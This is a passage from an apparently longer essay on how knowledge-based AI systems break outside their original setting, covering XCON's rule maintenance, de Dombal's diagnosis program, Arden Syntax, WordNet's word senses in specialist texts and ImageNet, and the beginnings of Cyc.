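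XCON had also assumed that every customer would set out the cabinets in a straight line in an indefinitely long room, so it could not calculate some cable lengths exactly. Another 100 or so rules accounted for customers' actual rooms. McDermott was pleased that these additions left the existing rules almost unchanged, which is good evidence that a rule base can absorb new demands while it is small.

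### Half the rules in a year

Adding rules for a new machine was harder when old rules mentioned particular models. *Configuring the Computer System*, a set of course notes from the University of Auckland, prints one XCON rule in full. The rule places a certain type of disk drive in a cabinet, and one of its fourteen conditions is that the computer is not a VAX-11/780, 782 or 785, or a VAX 8600 or 8650. A model that Digital launched after someone wrote this rule would not be on the list and would therefore meet the condition, so somebody had to check whether the rule suited the new machine.

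New machines account for only part of XCON's growth. Bobrow and colleagues classified some 2,500 rules that Digital and Carnegie Mellon had added to the original system by 1986. About 35 per cent dealt with new types of computer and about 15 per cent with extensions of the task, such as floor layout. The other half refined what XCON already did, mostly in major ways. These refinements were needed to finish the original job, and would have been necessary even if Digital's products had not changed.

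Later reports give the rate at which rules changed. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, put XCON at 6,200 rules after seven years, with approximately 50 per cent changing every year. That is

6,200 × 0.5 = 3,100 rules a year,

or about twelve every working day. Barker and O'Connor (1989), in *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*, looked back on a decade of this work. Stefik takes from them a total of about 17,500 rules and more than 31,000 components, and puts the share that changed at about 40 per cent a year. The yearly upkeep would then be 7,000 rules, or 28 every working day. Stefik's account treats XCON and XSEL, a companion program for salespeople, as one system. This may be why the total is so much higher than the Auckland notes' count of 10,129 for September 1988.

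Polit's *R1 And Beyond* gives a figure from the middle of this period, when XCON was in routine use and Digital had taken over its maintenance. Together the reports show the following growth.

| Date | Rules | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | McDermott |
| September 1979 | 750 | McDermott |
| June 1980, after a rewrite | 500 | McDermott |
| December 1980 | 850 | McDermott |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | Polit |
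| 1986 | 3,500 | Bobrow and colleagues |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Soloway and colleagues |
| September 1988 | 10,129 | University of Auckland |
| 1989, probably with XSEL | 17,500 | Stefik |

Maintainers change rules that have become false, but they also change rules to make room for others or to fix mistakes that were there from the start. So 3,100 a year is an upper limit on how many rules went out of date, although it is a fair measure of the maintenance work.

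Digital planned a group of twelve for its first year in charge of XCON: a manager, three people to collect component data, five to work on the rules, and three to deal with the factories and other users. XCON then had fewer than 1,000 rules. If one person could revise and test one rule a day, the 1987 rate of change would have required a dozen people for the rules alone. Bobrow and colleagues report that XCON took more than 50 person-years to grow from about 700 rules to 3,500, which is at most 56 additional rules per person per year. The corresponding figure for Cyc was about 10,000 assertions. The comparison is loose, since an XCON rule can have fourteen conditions and the 50 person-years cover all the work on the system, including changes to old rules. But it suggests that the time needed to enter a rule is a poor guide to how much time it takes to keep a system working.

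Maintainers also needed training. McDermott found that new ones took about three months to become proficient in OPS5, the language the rules were written in. Polit writes that Digital needed about a year, and a good deal of help from Carnegie Mellon, before it could maintain XCON itself. Digital later set up a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system, and warned that a system without updates would quickly become obsolete.

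### What RIME changed

By 1987, Soloway and colleagues considered XCON's performance satisfactory but found that it was getting harder to change. McDermott's group had seen this begin in 1980. Adding knowledge a piece at a time had left the program tangled, with groups of rules that a single general rule could replace. The group spent four person-months rewriting the whole program, and the new version could do more with 500 rules than the old one had done with 750.

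The tangle came back because of the nature of the task. A decision about one component can interfere with the placing of another hundreds of steps later, so XCON constantly looked ahead for conflicts. The rules that did this were full of special conditions, and the same kind of decision appeared in different forms in different places, so a maintainer who wanted to change how XCON chose a container, for example, could not just edit a single rule.

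Digital responded with RIME, a new rule language and a method for writing rules in it. According to Stefik, it had two main ideas. The first was to represent each kind of decision, such as choosing a device, a container for it or a place inside the container, once and under its own name. The second was to write each decision as a fixed sequence of steps: propose the options, eliminate the poorer ones, select one of the rest and carry it out. A maintainer with a new reason to reject a container would then know where in the rules to add that reason.

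This should make each change easier, but the number of changes still depends on how often Digital alters its products. How much labour RIME saved is uncertain, because Soloway and colleagues were assessing its potential while Digital was still writing the new version, and Stefik, writing later, says only that the guidelines were intended to simplify the work.

### Digital's return on the upkeep

Bobrow and colleagues still judged XCON's maintenance expensive but very worthwhile. They report that the system configured over 97 per cent of VAX-11 orders, faster and more accurately than before. Customers paid only once their machines were working, so a forgotten cable delayed payment for a whole computer. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* reports 80,000 orders by 1986, 95 to 98 per cent accuracy, and savings of $25 million a year. The Auckland notes report Digital's own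 claim of about $40 million a year.

These are a company's estimates of costs it avoided, and they are hard to check. But even a hundred maintainers paid $100,000 each would have cost $10 million a year, well under half of the lower figure. XCON is strong evidence that rules can be worth writing even when they go out of date quickly.

Digital had advantages that few other users of expert systems share. It designed the components itself, so it knew when one was about to change and could find out how. It also had a catalogue of every possible part. Mistakes showed up on the factory floor within weeks, and staff there reported them on a form. A hospital has no such catalogue of its patients, and nobody notifies it when they start to differ from the previous year's.

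### A diagnosis program outside Leeds

The surgeon F. T. de Dombal and colleagues at the University of Leeds built a program around 1970 to diagnose sudden abdominal pain. Its knowledge was tables of probabilities and not rules. For each of seven diagnoses, including appendicitis, a perforated ulcer and "non-specific" pain that usually passes without treatment, the tables gave the share of patients who had it and how often those patients had each finding. The team compiled the tables from the records of real patients. For a diagnosis D and findings f₁ to fₙ, the program used Bayes' theorem in the form

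P(D | f₁, …, fₙ) ∝ P(D) × P(f₁ | D) × … × P(fₙ | D).

It multiplied the figures for each diagnosis and then scaled the seven results so that they added up to 1. This method assumes that every patient has exactly one of the seven conditions, and that the findings are independent of one another among patients with the same condition.

In 1972 de Dombal's team reported in the *British Medical Journal* on 304 patients at Leeds. The program diagnosed 91.8 per cent of them correctly, while the most senior doctor to see each patient was correct for 79.6 per cent. The program never did as well anywhere else. Musen, Shahar and Shortliffe write in their textbook chapter on clinical decision-support systems that this was true even after adjustments for how common each disease was locally. They think the most likely reason is that doctors in different places record the same findings differently.

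An invented example shows why adjusting for local disease rates is not enough. Rebound tenderness, which is pain when the doctor stops pressing on the abdomen and lets go, is a sign of appendicitis. Suppose doctors in Leeds record it in 70 per cent of patients with appendicitis and 20 per cent of those with non-specific pain. The finding then multiplies the odds of appendicitis against non-specific pain by 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5. Doctors at another hospital record it more readily, in 90 and 60 per cent, so there it should multiply the odds by only 1.5. Suppose a patient with rebound tenderness at the second hospital had odds of appendicitis of 1 to 2 before the examination. Starting from those correct odds but using the Leeds tables, the program calculates odds of 1.75 to 1, a 64 per cent chance of appendicitis. The correct figure is 0.75 to 1, or 43 per cent, so the program chooses appendicitis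 when non-specific pain is more likely.

To use the program properly, another hospital would have to either record the findings and final diagnoses of many of its own patients and recalculate the tables, or train its doctors to examine patients and fill in the forms as the Leeds doctors did. Unlike XCON's rules, the tables would need no redesign. Most of the work is collecting cases, and the hospital would know which details to record.

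The program could still be useful away from Leeds. A trial by Adams and colleagues, published in the *British Medical Journal* in 1986, covered eight centres and 16,737 patients. The doctors' initial diagnoses were correct in 45.6 per cent of cases before the program arrived and in 65.3 per cent while it was available. The second figure measures doctors with the program's help, so it is not comparable with the 91.8 per cent from Leeds. The doctors also had to fill in a structured form for each patient, which may have improved their diagnoses regardless of what the computer suggested.

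### The curly braces problem

A medical rule can be true in two hospitals but run in only one of them. The Arden Syntax is a standard language for sharing such rules. Each rule, called a medical logic module, handles one decision and specifies the event that triggers it, the data it needs, the logic and the action to take.

A module might warn a doctor when a patient who takes the heart drug digoxin has a low potassium level, a dangerous combination. The logic is simple, and it is the same in Leeds and in Vermont. But the module has to get the potassium level from somewhere, and every hospital's database has its own structure and its own names. The designers left this part open. The author of a module writes the local database query between curly braces, roughly like this:

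`potassium := read last {local query for serum potassium}`

Another hospital can reuse everything in a module except the text inside the curly braces, which works only at the hospital where the author wrote it. The receiving hospital has to rewrite that text for every item of data in every module. People in the field call this the curly braces problem.

Whoever rewrites a query has to know the local column names and also whether the database keeps potassium from blood and urine samples apart, and whether "takes digoxin" should mean that a doctor prescribed it or that a nurse gave it. If they choose the list of prescriptions and it includes drugs that patients stopped taking months ago, the module will give false warnings without any error message. The sending hospital may have tested the module's logic thoroughly, but these problems aren't visible there.

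Hospitals can now exchange data in a common format, so that the query can also be reused from one hospital to another. The most widely used standard for this is FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), from HL7, the organisation that also maintains the Arden Syntax. FHIR defines a common format for laboratory results and prescriptions, and a rule can retrieve a result by its code in LOINC, an international catalogue of tests and measurements. American regulations required the makers of certified record systems to offer access through FHIR by the end of 2022, so the technical connection is now common in the United States.

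Hospitals still have a good deal of local work to do. Each one has to link its own test names to the shared codes and keep those links current, although it can do this once for all its rules rather than once for every pair of braces. FHIR also leaves many fields optional, so two systems can both conform to the standard while only one records when a patient stopped taking a drug. Shared codes also don't update the thresholds in rules. For example, troponin is a protein that leaks into the blood from damaged heart muscle. When a hospital switches to a more sensitive troponin test, the units and the cut-off for a possible heart attack can both change, and somebody has to find every rule that contains the old number.

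## WordNet's word meanings in specialist texts and picture labels

WordNet's difficulties outside its domain come from its list of word meanings. Some meanings are missing, the order of the rest suits one kind of text, and many of the distinctions are finer than a given task needs. Unlike XCON, whose rules went out of date because Digital kept changing its machines, WordNet has hardly any rules, and most of what it records about English words stays true for decades.

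### How a program picks a sense

In *Is Word Sense Disambiguation Dead in the LLM Era?*, Navigli (2026) gives the example of "shot", which can mean an injection, an attempt to score at basketball, a small glass of whisky or the flight of an arrow. A program that translates or indexes a text has to choose between such meanings, a task called word-sense disambiguation. It retrieves every WordNet synset that contains the word and picks one. Each synset has a short definition, and often synonyms and an example sentence.

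The simplest way to choose a word's meaning in a text is to always pick the first sense WordNet lists. WordNet puts the most frequent sense first, based on counts from hand-tagged text. Most of these counts come from SemCor, a collection in which people marked the WordNet sense of about 226,000 words. Its texts are American prose printed in 1961, so the order of senses mostly reflects how often each was used in that prose.

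Other methods use the surrounding text to choose a sense. One, published by Michael Lesk in 1986, picks the sense whose definition shares the most words with that text. Another follows WordNet's links to find the sense closest to the meanings of the neighbouring words. Supervised systems train on SemCor or similar collections to learn which words tend to appear near each sense.

The first-sense rule ignores the sentence a word appears in, yet it is hard to beat. It gets 61.6 per cent of words right on the general-English test used in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026). Navigli writes that until neural networks arrived, more sophisticated systems struggled to reach 70 per cent. Much of their success therefore depended on word frequencies, which change with the subject.

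### Missing senses, changed frequencies and fine divisions

Princeton released WordNet 3.0 in December 2006, the year Twitter started, and its only noun sense for "tweet" is the chirp of a small bird. A program that has to choose a WordNet sense for "tweet" in "the minister deleted the tweet" will therefore choose the chirp. It will give no warning, because the word has an entry. If the word were missing, the program could at least detect that the lookup had failed.

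In other cases WordNet lists the right sense, but a word's most common sense changes from one kind of text to another. In a novel, "interest" usually means curiosity, while in a bank's annual report it usually means money paid on a loan. WordNet has correct entries for both.

WordNet's senses can also be too fine-grained for the task. It has 17 noun senses of "field", and it lists "week" separately as any seven days and as seven days starting on a Sunday. Philippov and colleagues compared 100 words with several meanings in WordNet and five professional dictionaries, and found an average of 4.44 senses per word in WordNet and 3.24 in the dictionaries. The difference between the two senses of "week" rarely matters for a learner's dictionary or a translation program, and choosing the wrong one does no harm there, but a test that scores exact WordNet senses will count it as an error.

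The three failures need different repairs. Someone has to write a missing sense, but a change in how often a sense is used only requires a new count, and senses that are too fine can be merged.

### A word whose main sense changes

Suppose, using invented numbers, that "interest" has two senses and means curiosity in 80 per cent of its uses in general text but only 10 per cent in financial text. The first-sense rule always picks "curiosity", so its accuracy falls from 80 to 10 per cent. Reordering the senses by their frequency in financial text raises accuracy there to 90 per cent.

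An average can hide the failure. In a collection where nine tenths of the uses come from general text and one tenth from financial text, the original rule scores

0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 10 = 73 per cent,

which looks like a modest decline.

A system that uses the rest of the sentence can still have this problem. Suppose the neighbouring words indicate the right sense three times out of four in both kinds of text, and the system has learned from general text that the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of curiosity. When the neighbouring words indicate money, the system divides these odds by 3, which leaves 4 to 3 in favour of curiosity. It therefore never chooses "money", and gets 10 per cent of the uses in financial text right, exactly as the first-sense rule does. If it ignored the frequencies and relied only on the neighbouring words, it would get 75 per cent right.

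If the clue is right nine times out of ten, the odds after a clue for money are 4 to 9 against money, so the system follows the clue every time and is 90 per cent accurate in both kinds of text. If the clue is right less than 80 per cent of the time, the frequencies the system learned from general text override the clue in the financial sentence.

This is a prior shift, like the change in the share of dead trees between two parks. The example assumes that the clue works equally well everywhere, but an experiment from 2000 suggests that it does not.

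### Trained systems on a second corpus

Escudero, Màrquez and Rigau (2000), in *An Empirical Study of the Domain Dependence of Supervised Word Disambiguation Systems*, used sentences in which people had marked the WordNet senses of common nouns and verbs. Some sentences came from the *Wall Street Journal* and others from the Brown Corpus, the general collection of 1961 prose from which SemCor draws its texts. For 21 frequent words, they trained several learning methods on one source and tested them on both.

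When trained on the newspaper, the best method tested chose the right sense about 71 per cent of the time on the newspaper and about 47 per cent on the Brown Corpus. A system trained on the Brown Corpus scored about 59 per cent there and 52 per cent on the newspaper. Always choosing each word's most frequent sense in the newspaper would have scored 56 per cent on the newspaper, which is better than the system trained on the Brown Corpus did.

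They then tested whether differences in sense frequency explained the loss. They cut both parts down so that each sense made up the same share of the examples in both, then trained and tested again. The systems still did badly on the other part, so the neighbouring words must have differed too. A system trained on the *Wall Street Journal* learns "interest" from sentences about rates and bonds, and few such sentences occur in fiction.

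Escudero and colleagues also found that adding hand-tagged examples from the new corpus improved results. But for most of the methods, the old examples added so little that the team could have trained on the new ones alone. Only the best method gained consistently from using both. The work of tagging the first corpus was therefore largely wasted when the methods were applied to the second, although the list of senses stayed the same.

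In *Domain-Specific Sense Distributions and Predominant Sense Acquisition* (2005), Rob Koeling, Diana McCarthy and John Carroll looked only at how often each sense of a word occurs. They chose 41 nouns, many of them important in finance or sport, such as "share" and "goal". Annotators marked the WordNet sense of each noun in about a hundred sentences from each of three sources: the British National Corpus (general text), Reuters finance news and Reuters sport news.

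The researchers then compared several ways of choosing which sense of a noun to put first. One used the count from SemCor. The others needed no hand-tagging. A program collected words that occur in the same kinds of context as the noun, and ranked the noun's senses by how close they were to those words in WordNet. In financial news, for instance, the words used like "share" would include "stock" and "bond", which favours the sense "part of a company". The table shows the percentage of uses for which each method's first sense was correct.

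| Source of the first sense | General text | Finance | Sport |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemCor, tagged by hand | 32 | 34 | 16 |
| General text, untagged | 41 | 43 | 33 |
| Financial news, untagged | 39 | 50 | 24 |
| Sports news, untagged | 26 | 20 | 44 |
| Random choice | 20 | 20 | 19 |

In sports news, using each word's first sense from SemCor did worse than choosing a sense at random. Senses chosen based on sports news also did badly on finance text. In both finance and sport, choosing senses based on text from the same domain gave the best results, even though that text was untagged.

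These nouns are harder than average, partly because the researchers picked many of them for their connection with the two subjects, so accuracy would fall less across the whole vocabulary. The annotators also agreed only about two thirds of the time, which limits how well any method could score. Even so, the figures show that a simple recount can recover much of the lost accuracy. *Acquisition of Predominant Word Senses*, a longer treatment of the method by McCarthy, Koeling and colleagues, reports that nouns gain a great deal from a domain-specific first sense and verbs only a little. The automatic ranking also beat SemCor in general for nouns that occur fewer than five times in it, so WordNet's order for rare nouns was unreliable even without a change of subject.

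### A competition on environmental texts

In 2010 eleven teams tested their systems on texts from a single specialist field, in a competition described in *SemEval-2010 Task 17* (Agirre, Lopez de Lacalle and colleagues, 2010). The organisers took three documents in each of four languages from the European Centre for Nature Conservation and the World Wide Fund for Nature, all written for interested members of the public. The systems had to label 1,032 nouns and 366 verbs in the English documents with WordNet senses. Months earlier, the organisers had given the teams 113 related, unlabelled English documents, about 2.7 million words in total, so that they could adapt their systems.

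The first-sense rule, which takes its order of senses from general text, got 50.5 per cent right. Of the 29 English entries, five did better, one tied and 23 did worse. The lowest-scoring entry got 30.3 per cent, compared with 23.2 per cent for random choice.

The winning entry scored 55.5 per cent. Its team used WordNet's hierarchy to find the concepts most typical of the background documents, and was the only team to label examples by hand, about a hundred of them from the environmental field. This was the only English entry significantly better than the first-sense rule by the organisers' fairly strict test, which required that the confidence intervals of two systems not overlap.

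Another team's supervised system scored 50.5 per cent when trained on SemCor, which is labelled general text. Adding the background documents, which are unlabelled text from the right field, raised the score to 51.3, but using those documents alone lowered it to 38.0.

In the other languages, the best Dutch and Italian systems beat the first-sense rule by about 5 and 7 percentage points, but no Chinese system beat it. The organisers thought a first-sense rule based on environmental texts would surely have scored higher than the one they used, and Koeling's figures for finance and sport support this view.

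The competition did not measure missing terms. The organisers had planned to include specialist terms and multi-word expressions, but ran out of time and used only single nouns and verbs. Only one expert labelled the English documents, so nobody knows how often a second expert would have disagreed.

### Language models and WordNet's senses

Language models learn from far more text than SemCor contains. That text covers most subjects, and nobody has to label the senses in it. The models should therefore depend less on sense frequencies from one kind of prose, and the measurements support this.

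Meconi, Stirpe and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?*, gave models a sentence and the WordNet definitions of one of its words, and asked them to copy out the right definition. GPT-4o scored 82.3 on a standard general test, about the same as the best purpose-built system. In a second test, 42D, the words come from 42 subject domains and the right answer is never WordNet's first sense, so always choosing that sense scores zero. GPT-4o scored 76.8 on 42D, less than six points below its score on the general test, while the purpose-built systems dropped further. It scored only 45.6 on a set of items that all the older supervised systems had got wrong.

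By 2026 the best models had little room left to improve on the general test. Philippov and colleagues tested 57 models on 4,861 words, after three professional lexicographers had corrected part of the answer key. GPT-5.5 scored 95.6 per cent, Claude Fable 5 scored 95.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.9, while the strongest older systems scored about 85. On the uncorrected key, GPT-5.5 scored 91.8 per cent, close to the 91 per cent a human expert scored on a sample of the same items in the study by Meconi and colleagues.

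The models received the senses in WordNet's order, which might have helped them because the first sense is usually right. Philippov and colleagues therefore shuffled the order for five models. This cut the score for always choosing the first option from 61.6 to 25.2 per cent, but the models lost only 0.2 percentage points on average, so they were evidently using the sentences. These sentences come from general test sets, however, so the 42D result is a better measure of how models handle a change of domain.

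To improve the older systems, Philippov and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 relabel all of SemCor, which cost $866. Its labels differed from the human ones on 21 per cent of the words. The researchers then retrained three of the older systems on the new labels and changed nothing else. On test sets that GPT-5.5 had not relabelled, the three systems gained between 12 and 18 percentage points on words whose right sense was not WordNet's first, and lost between 0.5 and 3.3 on the others. It seems that the original annotators had chosen the first sense too often, and the systems had learned to do the same. Part of the apparent effect of moving to new texts thus came from errors in the training labels, which did less harm on familiar texts.

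Fine sense distinctions are now the main obstacle to a higher score. Philippov and colleagues had a panel of models pick out 363 doubtful items, and three lexicographers independently chose a sense for each. All three agreed on only 35.5 per cent of the items. When the researchers merged closely related senses, the same answers matched on 63.1 per cent, and the best models' accuracy on the full test rose to 98.7 per cent. These were the hardest items, so lexicographers would agree more often on ordinary ones, but a program can hardly learn distinctions that professionals don't draw consistently.

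In *WiC is Not WSD*, Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in open models. Given a list of broad senses for each of 20 words, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 chose the correct one 97 per cent of the time. The models did much worse when they had to decide, without a list, whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. One judged that "club" had different meanings because one sentence was about a social club and the other about a decision-making body, while the human annotators had counted both as an organised group. Often the model had interpreted both sentences correctly but separated the meanings differently from the annotators.

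Navigli still finds weaknesses with less common senses, particularly in translation, but much of the evidence comes from models that are now several generations old. A missing sense remains a problem for any model that must choose from WordNet's list. In the test by Philippov and colleagues, at least two lexicographers replied that no answer was possible for 27 of the 363 items, but the models had to choose a sense every time. Removing the list may solve this problem. When Meconi and colleagues had models generate their own explanations of a word's meaning, up to 98 per cent of the explanations were right.

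### An attempt to build a biomedical WordNet

Most specialist fields have thousands of terms that no general dictionary contains. Poprat, Beisswanger and Hahn (2008) tried to build a WordNet for programs that read biomedical papers, and reported the result in *Building a BioWordNet by Using WordNet's Data Formats and WordNet's Software Infrastructure*, subtitled "A Failure Story".

The team planned to convert existing ontologies into WordNet's file format rather than write the entries themselves. Biologists had already organised much of their vocabulary in the Open Biomedical Ontologies, a public collection of more than 60 ontologies on subjects such as genes, proteins and cells. The largest contained up to 60,000 classes and over 150,000 synonyms. After the conversion, all the programs written for WordNet, including a widely used library for measuring how similar two concepts are, would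 work on biomedical terms without reprogramming.

In theory, the structure of an ontology matched WordNet's well. Each class would become a synset, with the class's name and synonyms as the synset's words and the class's definition as its definition. WordNet's hierarchy could also record that one class was a kind of another. Grind, a program supplied with WordNet, would turn the converted file into an index for the other programs to search.

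WordNet's format dates from the 1980s, when its designers wanted plain text that people could read and edit. Each synset is one line. The line for "monkey", for example, contains the word, a pointer to "primate" and a definition. A word's spelling is also its identifier. If several synsets in one file contain the same spelling, they are distinguished by a number from 0 to 15 after the word, so a file can hold at most 16 meanings of a word. "Field" can have 17 because WordNet spreads its entries over 45 files. The limit did little harm in general English, but the team had to leave out some biomedical names and synonyms that had too many meanings to fit.

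They also lost most of the relations. WordNet can record that one thing is a kind of another or a part of it. The ontologies also recorded other relations, such as that one tissue develops from another or that one item is a variant of another. WordNet had no way to record these, and adding one would probably have meant rewriting all the software that reads the format.

Chemical names are full of brackets, commas and plus signs, many of which have a special function in WordNet's files, so the team had to replace 31 different characters with codes. They also had to mark any number at the end of a name as part of the name, because Grind would otherwise read it as a label for one of a word's meanings. It would take the protein name IL2, for example, as meaning number 2 of a word "IL". Grind reported an error for unmarked names such as CD25, because the labels only go up to 15, but it would misread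 names ending in a number of 15 or below without reporting an error.

The team could find no documentation for other limits. Grind crashed on any word longer than 425 characters, which excluded some chemical names, and on any synset with more than about a thousand others directly below it. The only message was "segmentation fault", a general memory error that gives no line number, so the researchers found the causes by removing entries from the file a few at a time until the crashes stopped.

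Grind eventually produced an index for the largest resource, a thesaurus from the US National Cancer Institute, and reported no errors. But WordNet's own search program found nothing in the index, and its graphical browser crashed. Two independent programs also failed. The team confirmed that the index contained the entries, but gave up because the file was too large to search by hand for the cause.

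They advised WordNet's developers to redesign the format using a modern standard such as XML or OWL, a language for writing ontologies, and to adapt the software to it. Better error messages alone would have helped. In *WordNet-Inspired Terminological Resources for Bio-NLP*, Beisswanger, Poprat and Hahn (2008) proposed building the biomedical resource directly in a format such as OWL, and discussed what joining it to the general WordNet would require.

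The difficulty lay in fitting the biomedical ontologies to a format designed for ordinary English words, not in their content, which specialists had already written and organised. The team never finished BioWordNet, so they could not test whether it would help programs read papers. Their failure also doesn't prove that WordNet can't be extended to a specialist field. Poprat and colleagues cite earlier extensions for medicine, architecture and technical reports, though they found no account of how those projects had dealt with the software.

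### Nouns as labels for photographs

WordNet's largest use outside its original domain was in labelling pictures. ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million photographs that Jia Deng, Fei-Fei Li and colleagues introduced in 2009, uses WordNet's noun synsets as its categories. They searched the web for each synset's words, then paid online workers to check the photographs against its definition. ImageNet has nearly 22,000 categories, arranged in WordNet's hierarchy. A subset with 1,000 categories became the standard test for image recognition, and the rapid growth of deep learning started after a neural network won on it in 2012.

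Miller's team had collected nouns that English speakers use, whether or not a photograph could show what they refer to. This matters most for nouns that describe people. "Philanthropist" belongs in any dictionary, but nobody can tell from a photograph that someone is a philanthropist. A dictionary should also include insults, because readers come across them and need to know what they mean, but labelling a stranger's photograph with one insults that person.

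*Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2020) audited the 2,832 categories that ImageNet had taken from the part of WordNet below "person". It classed 1,593 of them (56 per cent) as unsafe. Some were slurs or otherwise offensive, and others concerned matters such as religion or sexual orientation that a photograph does not show. The unsafe categories contained about 600,000 photographs.

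Yang and colleagues asked online workers to rate from 1 to 5 how easy each of the remaining 1,239 categories was to picture. Only 158 averaged at least 4, so fewer than 6 per cent of all the person categories were both inoffensive and easy to picture. They named WordNet's stagnant vocabulary and the attempt to illustrate every category as causes of the problem. The second was a decision by ImageNet's builders, who could have chosen a shorter list. The 1,000-category subset has only three categories of people, one of which is scuba divers, so the audit has little bearing on the results that made ImageNet famous.

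Labels for wild animals also contain many errors, even though a species is visible and has an agreed definition. For *Bugs in the Data* (Luccioni and Rolnick, 2022), ecologists checked all 13,450 validation photographs in the 1,000-category subset's 269 wild-animal categories, 50 per category. They found 12 per cent of the labels wrong, or about 1,600 photographs. In some categories, more than 90 per cent were wrong. Many categories were also badly defined or overlapped with others, so two labels could both be right for one animal.

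WordNet causes only some of these problems. A web search for a rare species often returns pictures of a common relative, and an online worker with a one-line definition may not see the difference. These mistakes would happen with any list of species. The overlaps between categories do come from WordNet, which mixes everyday names with scientific ones. That suits a dictionary because people use both, but an image classifier needs categories that exclude one another.

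Outside the animals, ImageNet's 1,000 categories include both "sunglass" and "sunglasses". WordNet defines a sunglass as a lens for starting fires with sunlight, but hardly anyone now uses the word that way. A web search for it finds dark glasses, so ImageNet ended up with two categories of much the same pictures. WordNet's entry is correct, but as with "interest" in a bank's report, the frequencies of the word's senses had changed, here between the dictionary and the web.

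### Why people kept using WordNet, and who maintains it

Researchers knew about most of these faults and used WordNet anyway. Princeton gave it away under a licence that allowed commercial use. Its structure takes a few minutes to explain, and by 2008 it covered more than 150,000 words and expressions. Poprat and colleagues had wanted to build on it for these reasons, and because others had written well-maintained programs for it. Groups working on other languages copied the design, and later resources such as BabelNet, which combines WordNet with Wikipedia, built on its synsets. Cyc's developers also linked their concepts to it.

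WordNet's faults were tolerable for many purposes. A search engine that adds synonyms to a query can still work with a few bad ones, and someone who needs to know only that a maple is a plant is not affected by the 17 senses of "field". A publisher's dictionary might have had better-judged senses, but researchers could not freely copy or share it. ImageNet's builders needed thousands of categories in a hierarchy, and WordNet offered them ready-made. The two audits show the problems this later caused, but without WordNet the builders might have started with far fewer categories.

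Princeton no longer develops WordNet. It released the last version, 3.1, in 2011, and says on its website that it lacks the staff and funding to take suggestions. John McCrae, at the University of Galway in Ireland, leads a group of volunteers who continue the work as Open English WordNet, an open-source project that he and colleagues described in 2020. Anyone can report an error or propose a new synset on GitHub, a website for shared software projects, and the project has published new releases roughly once a year since 2019. The team also distributes the data in XML and RDF, two of the standard formats that Poprat and colleagues had asked for, as well as in the old format.

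This slowly deals with missing words, and it fixes the worst problems with the file format. It helps users less if they are tied to an older version. Hand-tagged collections and test sets refer to the senses of a particular release, and the numbers that identify synsets can change in the next one. When Philippov and colleagues tested 57 language models in 2026, they still used senses from WordNet 3.0 as the answer choices, although Princeton had released that version twenty years earlier.

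## How Cyc was meant to cure brittleness

Anyone who wanted to use MYCIN or WordNet in a new field had to add knowledge about that field. The Cyc project set out to write down, once, the knowledge that people in every field take for granted, so that a program could use it when its specialist rules didn't cover a case.

### The 1985 hypothesis

Lenat and colleagues argued that people fall back on more general knowledge when their expertise does not cover a case. They do so reluctantly, because general knowledge is weaker than expertise. For example, a doctor knows that people sometimes lie, which rarely decides a diagnosis but may explain a puzzling one. If general knowledge does not help, people look for an analogy. The doctor might think of an infection as an invading army and consider how to contain it.

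Both methods need a very large knowledge base, because it must already contain the relevant general fact or the remote subject that supplies the analogy. Lenat had learned this from EURISKO and from an earlier program, AM, which looked for new concepts in mathematics. Each program made some interesting discoveries, then stopped making them once it had used up the ideas he had given it.

A large knowledge base was also supposed to make new entries easier to add. To enter Britannia metal, an alloy, someone would copy the entry for pewter and change whatever differed. A system with a couple of hundred entries seldom contains a close match, but one with a million usually would.

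### Six exceptions to one rule

The main example in the 1985 paper is the rule that a patient who answers yes to "do you have x?" has x. The paper describes how Cyc would derive exceptions to this rule from entries written without medicine in mind.

1. The expert explains each term in the rule by finding its place in the hierarchy. "Asked in interview" goes in as a kind of querying. If patients are missing, the expert copies the entry for students, who are also people receiving a service, and changes the service to medical care.
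2. The program looks up all the ways in which asking in an interview can fail. It finds nothing, because the new entry contains only a link to querying.
3. The definition of "all the ways it fails" includes a method for working out a missing list: split the action into its parts and collect the ways in which each part can fail. By following the links upwards, the program finds that the parts include communicating and remembering.
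4. Neither has a list of failures, but both have conditions for success. The listener must understand the message, the speaker must want to convey it, and the memory must be accurate. The program negates each condition to get a way of failing.
5. This produces six exceptions. The patient misunderstood the question, did not want to give the true answer, or misremembered it. The doctor did not really want to ask the question, misunderstood the reply, or misremembered what it meant.

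The program can treat one of the six as unlikely, because doctors provide a service to their patients and so have little reason to mislead them with a false question.

The list of exceptions has no natural end. A deaf patient might not hear the question, and the doctor might take the silence for "I don't know". The program also produces only possibilities, so it still needs evidence to tell whether this patient lied.

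To illustrate analogy, Lenat and colleagues returned to the comparison of medicine to warfare, with bacteria as enemy soldiers and drugs as weapons. If Cyc had a military rule about using infiltrators to undermine an enemy from within, but no medical counterpart, it could propose one and make most of the substitutions itself. Matching entries also produces useless analogies, such as one between juries and doughnuts because both come in twelves. Lenat and colleagues admitted that it was difficult to find an example of problem-solving by analogy that did not look contrived, and they put off testing it until the system was finished. Lenat did not mention analogy in his 1995 report, although it had been half of the original hypothesis.

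### What an encyclopedia leaves out

The team planned to start with about 400 articles from a one-volume encyclopedia, each of a different type. Between 10 and 50 less specialised workers would then add the other 30,000 or so by copying and editing.

The first article was three sentences on coke, the fuel. Entering what it stated did not take long, but a reader also has to know that half a piece of coke is still a piece of coke, that fuel is normally used up when it releases its energy, and that nobody runs an industrial process unless the product is worth more than the ingredients. McCarthy suggested two harder sentences: "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." A reader assumes Wellington heard the news, but would not assume it if the dead man had been Napoleon's barber. To explain the difference, the team entered facts about fame and rivalry, then about why people pass on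 news, and ended up with a hierarchy of human goals.

By 1990 the team had changed its goal from entering the facts stated in encyclopedias to entering the knowledge readers need to understand them, according to *Cyc* (2025), a history that Yuxi Liu, a doctoral student at Berkeley, compiled from papers, talks, press reports and archived web pages.

### CycL and rules with exceptions

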